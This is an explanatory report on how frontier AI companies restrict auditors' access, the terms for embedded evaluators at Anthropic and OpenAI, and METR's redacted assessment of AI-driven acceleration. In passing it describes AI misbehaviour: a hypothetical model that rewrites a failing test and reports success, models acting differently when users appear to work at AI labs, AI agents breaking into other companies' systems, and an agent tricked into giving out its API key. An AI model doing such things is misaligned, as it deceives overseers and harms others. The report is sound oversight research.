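# Who verifies the auditors when access to frontier AI models is restricted

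## Why restricted access moves trust from AI companies to auditors

In an AI audit, an outside body examines a company's AI models or safety practices and reports what it finds. Some of these bodies call themselves evaluators or assessors, but they do much the same job, so this report calls them all auditors. Audits exist because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make safety claims that outsiders have no good way to test. Suppose a company announces that its new model gives no useful help to someone building a biological weapon. A customer, a journalist or a member of parliament can put questions to the finished product, but no outsider can inspect the model's internals, try its earlier versions or read the company's notes on what went wrong in testing without the company's permission. The public therefore has to trust either the company or someone the company has let in.

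Giving an auditor access to a restricted model helps a good deal, but the public then has to trust the auditor too, and the auditor's work is about as hard to check as the company's.

### What the companies keep closed

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, that training sets. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines without the company's filters or monitoring. During training, the company also saves copies called checkpoints, which let an investigator see how the model behaved at an earlier point, for instance before the company trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The company's records include the training data, logs of training runs and of what the model did when staff used it, internal test results, and incident reports.

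Companies have real reasons to restrict access to their models. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product, and the company cannot get it back. Authorized testers could also misuse a model. They sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the trained refusals, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use one for a cyberattack. Even limited access can expose trade secrets. Some interfaces return log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each candidate for the next word, and outsiders can use these to infer details of the model's size and architecture.

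*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information would not be enough. Much of what matters, it says, is confidential for good reason and takes an expert to interpret, while public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether somebody softened a bad result. A company can give the same reasons for refusing access whether it is protecting its weights or hiding an embarrassing test.

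### Querying a model, inspecting it, reading the files

An auditor with black-box access can only send the model prompts and read its responses, perhaps along with its chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer. This kind of testing is much better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it is absent. One working cyberattack proves the danger is real, but a failure to produce one may only mean that the model refused a task it could do, that it performed below its best, or that the auditor never found the right prompt.

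Inspecting the model's internals narrows those gaps. With grey-box access, the auditor sees some of the internals, such as log-probabilities or activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer). With white-box access, the auditor sees all of them and can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether an ability that looked absent was only dormant. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that auditors who can see a model's internal state probe its defences more effectively than those who can only query it.

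Auditors can learn things from a company's records that they can't learn by prompting its model, such as whether the company ran a test forty times and published the best run, or which variant of the model it used. But records also have limits. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo considers a million documents as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors need access to people above all.

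Structured access is a middle option between full closure and handing over a copy. The company keeps the originals and lets others use a model, its data or its records under set conditions. The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane set out the idea in 2022 as an alternative to open release. For an audit, this can mean an interface through which the auditor runs some grey-box and white-box tools on the company's servers. The company can also require non-disclosure agreements, issue accounts that expire, set up reading rooms on its premises and log who opened which file.

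How much access auditors need is still an open question. Signatories of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but nobody has defined that word precisely. Charnock and colleagues try to define it by separating what the auditor can do with the model, what the company tells the auditor about it, and how long the auditor has. From these they build three levels of access, which they believe match three phrases in the code.

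| Level | Use of the model | Information | Phrase in the EU code | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the audit |

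On this reading, "best practice" means the lowest level of access. A company could truthfully say it had followed best practice even if its auditor saw only the model's answers. The length of access also matters, and it ranges from no time before release to more than 20 working days. More time lets auditors design their own tests and rerun the ones that broke, but it takes up company staff time and may delay the launch.

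### The chain of trust

Without an auditor, a safety claim reaches the public by a short route:

model and records → company → public

An auditor lengthens it:

model and records → company → auditor → company → public

The AI company decides what the auditor may see and usually has some say over what the auditor may publish. Brundage and colleagues describe private contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see, under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

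When a company reports its own tests, readers have to trust it to do so honestly. When an auditor reports instead, readers have to trust that the company showed the auditor the right model and complete files, that the auditor knew where to look and wrote down what it saw, and that nothing important was left out of the published report. On the whole this is still an improvement, because the auditor has seen far more than readers ever will and has less to gain from good results. That holds only while the auditor avoids capture, which means letting its judgement serve the company it depends on.

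Audits vary in how much their results still depend on trusting the company's own word. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale of assurance, on which only a top-level audit could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the upper two levels not yet feasible.

Unlike accountants, AI auditors examine something that may behave differently for them than for ordinary users, so even an honest audit may misdescribe what those users see. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be, even when the task is the same. The effects were small on average, Krywko writes, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models' reasoning traces sometimes revealed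 this, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models' traces no longer do.

### Why there are so few auditors

If hundreds of teams could inspect a frontier AI model, the public would not need to rely on any one of them. One obstacle is a shortage of experts. Chiodo says that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that nobody can audit a role the audit team lacks. AI companies want to hire most of the people who could fill such a team.

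Money also constrains both the company and the auditor. The company has to spare staff to supervise the visit, and the auditor needs a lot of computing power. METR, a nonprofit that tests models from most of the leading developers, relies on donations and says on its website that the companies have provided it with model access and tokens, the units they use to measure usage.

Each additional auditor also increases the risk of leaks, and an auditor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes precautions that include six levels of confidentiality, mock questioning of new staff, and an animal codename for every unreleased model. Only the researchers on a given evaluation may generate or see that model's outputs. This is sensible security, but it also means that most of METR's own employees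 cannot check their colleagues' work.

METR (2026) describes two security incidents from spring 2026. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. An AI had written much of the app, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. The key gave access only to publicly available models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use the models so heavily that strange errors look normal, and partly because the AI developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill.

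In May, hackers who may have been after frontier models attacked METR's public systems. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to phish staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally left open a way into a database of unpublished results. The database was meant to hold only material on non-sensitive models, but it also contained some data from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had reached the same opening, but METR saw no sign that they found a way through it.

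METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either case, and its security consultant, Calif, validated the findings on the March theft. Everyone else has to trust METR's published account, which it showed to several AI companies beforehand and reworded slightly after their comments. A month before the first break-in, METR already held a SOC 2 Type I certificate, an outside opinion that its security controls were suitably designed. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. A smaller auditor might struggle to afford similar measures, and an AI company could reasonably see the episode as a reason not to give more auditors access.

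### What a clean report is worth

*Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, provides the standard way to think about an audit report that lists no faults. It defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. This is the chance of finding a fault multiplied by the chance of reporting it once found. An auditor who finds nine faults in ten but reports only one in nine of those has a quality of 0.1, the same as an auditor who finds one fault in ten and reports every fault found.

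Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, so the chance of a fault before any audit is 20%. Suppose also that auditors raise no false alarms, so all 800 sound models get clean reports. An auditor of quality 0.6 reports 120 of the faulty models and passes the other 80. Of the 880 models with clean reports, 80 are faulty, or about 9%. At a quality of 0.95, only 10 faulty models pass and the figure drops to about 1%. At 0.1, 180 pass and the figure is about 18%, barely below the original 20%. In general, with a prior chance *p* and a quality *q*, the chance of a fault after a clean report is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

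The reader sees the same clean report in all three cases and can't tell from it whether the audit was nearly conclusive or close to worthless.

An auditor's track record helps less than one might hope. Suppose a fifth of models are faulty, and the reader thinks it equally likely that an auditor catches 95% of faulty models or only 10%. The auditor then clears ten different models in a row. A good auditor would do this about 12% of the time and a poor one about 82% of the time, so the chance that the auditor is poor rises from 50% to 87%, because a good one would probably have found a fault by now. But a reader who does not know how many models are faulty could just as well conclude that these ones are safe. Clean reports alone cannot separate safe models from weak auditors, so somebody has to check the auditor by other means.

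### From short tests to the White House accord

At first, outside testers often had only a few days with a model just before its release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Access widened in early 2026. For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. According to METR's list of reviews, one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

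On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed that outside evaluators, called embedded auditors, work inside the company. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and a right to publish. Their publications could be redacted, but findings could not be removed merely for being unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the setup was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

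By then the White House was also under pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and 73% of respondents to a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The accord has four layers (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026): companies should run internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of independent directors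 oversee the whole process.

That is much less than Amodei had offered. The four layers send the external auditor's report to the board committee and don't mention publication. Nothing forces a company to comply, either. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and the phrase "morally binding" is Trump's.

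On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a critical gap. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in strict entry rules, but the objection stands because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring the firm that helped design its controls.

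## What auditors are allowed to see and to publish

Suppose an AI company uses an unreleased model to write some of its own code. One night the code fails a test, so the model rewrites the test and then reports that everything works. The company's log records the whole episode. Before the public can read about it in an auditor's report, the finding has to get past six points at which the company can stop it:

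1. The scope of the audit has to cover this model and the company's internal use of it.
2. The records that the company shares have to include that night's log.
3. Staff who know how often this happens have to be free to tell the auditor.
4. The company reads the draft before the public does, and can dispute it.
5. The company can ask for redactions, which may remove the episode or the evidence for it.
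6. The auditor needs the right to publish whatever is left.

In October and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and several of their auditors published many of the terms that apply at these points.

### The older contracts

OpenAI used to have full control over what its auditors could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its contracts with auditors. One excerpt required the auditor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. It also treated unreleased models, their outputs and anything the auditor discovered by using them as confidential. Another excerpt made the contract's terms confidential, so an auditor bound by it could not disclose them without OpenAI's consent.

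OpenAI said it reviewed drafts to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. It listed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such a review. Readers can't tell from the list whether OpenAI ever blocked a report, and an auditor whose report it blocked would have had trouble saying so.

Anthropic held similar powers. On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it. According to METR's account, relayed in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to small changes of wording and some better experiments but did not change the conclusions. Anthropic held the same powers when SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the chemical and biological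 part of an earlier report. SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 further pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. An auditor could evidently learn a lot even when Anthropic held a veto.

For the early-2026 pilot with four companies, METR first wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public version only after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose.

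### Five minimum conditions

After Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Six days later more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Some signatories would therefore benefit from better terms for auditors, but they also know from experience which terms hinder their work.

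The first of the five conditions is independence. No AI company should own or govern the auditor, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The auditor should also have full editorial control. The second condition is variety. A company should embed several auditors with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

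The third condition is transparency about methods, findings, access and terms. Auditors should be able to go directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Under the fourth condition, the company may not retaliate against an auditor for unflattering conclusions, and the auditor's funding should be secure enough to survive them. Under the fifth, auditors should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees. The only exception is data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

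Signing the letter does not bind any company. The signatories say conditions like these should be standardised and enforced, and they cite AEF-1, the Forum's written standard for the terms of an outside evaluation, as one example. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1.

### Which models, and which questions

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as auditors. As 春夏冬 explains, Anthropic sorts its auditors into three tiers. On the first, Anthropic decides what information a narrow investigation needs and has to approve the report. On the second, the auditor sees more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require certain redactions. The third tier has much the same publication rights but gives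 the auditor access close to an employee's, and METR is the only auditor on it.

METR's six-person team has company hardware, desks, and about the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. The team can therefore watch a model during training as well as test it afterwards, and might find the rewritten test without anyone at Anthropic pointing it out.

OpenAI divided the work differently. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four auditors, and each has its own assignment:

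- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring such behaviour out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run METR sets its own priorities.
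- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating).
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help to find and fix problems during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

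The public might never learn about the rewritten test through these four assignments, even if all four auditors did their work well. METR's assignment covers one training run, and the episode happened in everyday use. Apollo's covers internal use, but cheating on a coding test may not count as subversion. Transluce studies this kind of cheating, but it may not publish results about a model that OpenAI keeps internal. Goodfire would take the finding to OpenAI first.

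Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that auditors then try to verify or falsify them, so that both sides know beforehand what would count as a failure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers current claims too imprecise to verify and says that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. I find this objection hard to answer. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, thinks auditors would do better to investigate like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks and looking for evidence.

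 An audit built on a list of claims will miss any danger about which the company has made no claim.

Apollo and Cotra agree, however, that auditors need to see much more than a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to worrying behaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that embedding auditors in the company gives them deeper access under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous audits with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which goes well beyond a pilot of six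 weeks or four months.

### Which records

In its pilot with OpenAI, Transluce will get raw chains of thought from a few models, selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises a public account of what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected the conclusions.

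Such an account would show readers the gaps Transluce knew about, but it could not mention a log Transluce had never heard of. Employees learn that such logs exist by browsing internal systems and reading colleagues' messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's four auditors can read the company's internal Slack, where staff message each other. If engineers discussed the rewritten test there, the auditors would not see the conversation.

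Anthropic lists what METR may not see. Its examples are customer data, legally privileged communications, and model architecture. It excludes architecture because METR also works with competitors, and argues that leaking such details would be damaging and that they seldom matter to a risk assessment. When they do matter, Anthropic will share them with explicit internal approval. A short list of exclusions is better for readers than a list of permitted files because it shows them what was missing. Readers still have to rely on Anthropic to judge when an excluded detail is relevant.

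### What staff may say

If a log shows that a model rewrote a test once, an engineer might know that it happens every week, or that a manager decided not to look into it. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only to employees the company has approved. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx said that only two of the four auditors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that auditors can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved.

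Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the point is true. If the engineer says that the model rewrites tests every week, for example, Apollo can look for the pattern in the logs or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

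It is reasonable to ask for attestation, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a company is more accountable for a false statement it signed than for an engineer's faulty memory. But asking for an attestation means telling OpenAI what somebody said, and on a small team that may be enough to identify the speaker. Readers would also find a refusal hard to interpret, since OpenAI might decline because the statement is wrong, confidential, or embarrassing.

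Employees had a recent reason to be careful. On 1 October 2026, six weeks before the pilot's announcement, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers for violating its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

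OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who dispute the company's account. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI calls their conduct a "breach of trust" and denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

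Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Either way, other employees have seen that they could lose their jobs over a mistake in dealing with an auditor, or at least that colleagues believe they could. An approved list might reassure some of them by making clear who may talk, but it doesn't help an employee who has something to report and isn't on the list. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns and affirms their right to go to government agencies, but a private auditor isn't one. The fourth of the five conditions in the Evaluator Forum's letter protects auditors from retaliation, but none explicitly protects the employees who talk to them.

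### From draft to publication

OpenAI will see Transluce's report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Non-public information could cover almost anything an embedded auditor learns. If they disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

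Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce. The log of the rewritten test, for example, would embarrass OpenAI and also reveal how its internal tools work, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality even if its motive were to avoid embarrassment.

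Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also notes. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, and that it had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment may have run under separate terms.

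In such cases, METR is protected by its right to disclose that a company made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Apollo Research has a similar right, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". These rights improve on contracts whose own terms were secret, because readers who know that a company redacted an auditor's main evidence can at least put less weight on the conclusion.

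Auditors can also comment on what a company removes from its own reports. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on its model Opus 4.6 and assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and the stated reasons for them. In its October review, METR recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had withheld.

The companies' case for keeping some control is strongest at this stage. Anthropic does not want to publish safety evidence that could help malicious actors or competitors. It would rather show that evidence to an auditor, who would then publish reasoned conclusions and as much of the evidence as can be shared. Anthropic compares this to the examiners that banking supervisors place inside the largest banks, but those examiners answer to a public authority, while METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation and under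 contract.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable but wants auditors to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can evaluate the auditors' work. Cotra writes that outside scientists will generally have to trust that an auditor is not lying, but should not also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra offers as a good example, described its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

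The published terms compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Evaluator Forum's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Models, data and records relevant to four claims | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Equal to that of senior risk staff |
| Staff | Encouraged to talk as to a colleague | Approved list; attestation or independent confirmation before publication | No interviews listed in the terms | Candid one-to-one conversations |
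| Grounds for redaction | Categories set in advance, applied by Anthropic | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | A few critical interests, for a limited time |
| Publication | No company veto | Two public reports | Released models only; full findings go to a board committee | Findings and evidence |
| May the auditor disclose its limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

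### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible because the accord asks for little. Altman promised much more on 12 September, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement does not mention that promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of auditors and OpenAI's willingness to act without being forced to, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

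Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said auditors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use. This includes checkpoints, source code and training data when an assignment calls for them. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details.

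The critics are right on the narrow point that this first phase does not provide employee-like access. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access". As Von Arx remarked, an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack account would be unusual.

Anthropic has come closer to the access that the Evaluator Forum's signatories want, but so far with only one auditor, while they want several at each company. Anthropic says it hopes to give more auditors its top tier of access eventually, and it has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded auditors' funding, access and independence. Until some authority sets common terms, each company will keep negotiating with each auditor over how much the public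 learns.

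## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic and its redacted evidence

On 5 November 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was probably the main reason. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

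The speed matters because progress could compound if each model helps to build a better one, leaving outsiders less and less time to respond. Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a stock-market filing that week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already had.

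### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. They saw figures on training runs, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

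METR did not try the unreleased models itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which consists of data, analyses and interviews. Brinsa adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the models. Anthropic supplied free tokens, but METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR therefore could not rerun a benchmark on an unreleased model to check the score in Anthropic's records.

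METR took no payment. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and readers know about the check only because METR disclosed it.

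*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing for what could be the largest public share offering ever. News of rapid progress might please investors even if it alarmed regulators. METR's publication of that news is therefore weak evidence that it could have published something Anthropic really disliked.

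### Where "twice as fast" comes from

METR's headline figure is a judgement, shared by most of its team, about progress on well-specified tasks. It puts Anthropic's pace in October 2026 at roughly double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one that can be clearly stated and graded, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work. It also said it would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. That range reflects the team's sense of its own uncertainty and was not calculated statistically, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval.

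The calculated part of the case uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. The method behind it, item response theory, is also used to score school exams. A model of ability *c* should solve this share of the tasks in a benchmark of difficulty *d*:

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives one half. With results from enough models and benchmarks, a computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together.

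METR placed the models' abilities on a timeline, dating unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval for that estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate varies more widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

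The assumption has such an effect because the scores depend on how much harder one task is than another, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose the best model scores 100 one year, 110 the next and 129 the year after. The gains are 10 and 19 points, so progress has sped up 1.9 times. If the hardest tasks belong closer together on the scale, the third model might score only 121, and the speed-up would shrink to 1.1 times, even though each model has solved the same tasks as before.

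METR also ran the analysis with models from all developers included, and the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make some of the later rise illusory. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the mixed comparison misleading. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

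METR made an even rougher estimate of AI's share, guessing that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, and 80% of the added speed comes from AI, Anthropic's progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

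Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much AI contributed. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, conducted by emoji vote, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, or find that the idea doesn't work.

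### Which figures a reader can recompute

Outsiders can redo a little of this arithmetic using Anthropic's scores, but they can't check the scores. Most of the benchmarks behind AECI are internal to Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can run an unreleased model.

| Figure | What it means | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement of the speed-up, from all the evidence it saw | Nothing beyond comparing it with the public part |
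| 1.3 to 3 | Speed-ups that would not have surprised METR | Nothing; it is a judgement |
| 1.9 | Growth in AECI scores since October 2025, divided by earlier growth | Fit the trend again to the scores on the published chart |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% interval for that ratio, from uncertainty in the scores | Nothing without the benchmark results behind each score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The ratio under other assumptions | Leave out some models and refit; a new difficulty scale needs the hidden results |
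| 1.4 | The ratio with all developers' models included | Compare the released models with Epoch AI's public index, which uses a different scale |
| About 80% | METR's guess at AI's share of the current acceleration | Nothing; Anthropic redacted the reasons |

Someone unwilling to rely on Anthropic's figures could use only public models, but might reach a different answer. Mowshowitz points out that the released models are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. The internal models' scores make that explanation hard to believe, but outsiders cannot measure them.

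As a different kind of check, Cotra asked what Anthropic's researchers would have to do for progress to double. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If each had supplied half of the old growth and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra assumes two to three times. In a simple economic model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on a speed-up of about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

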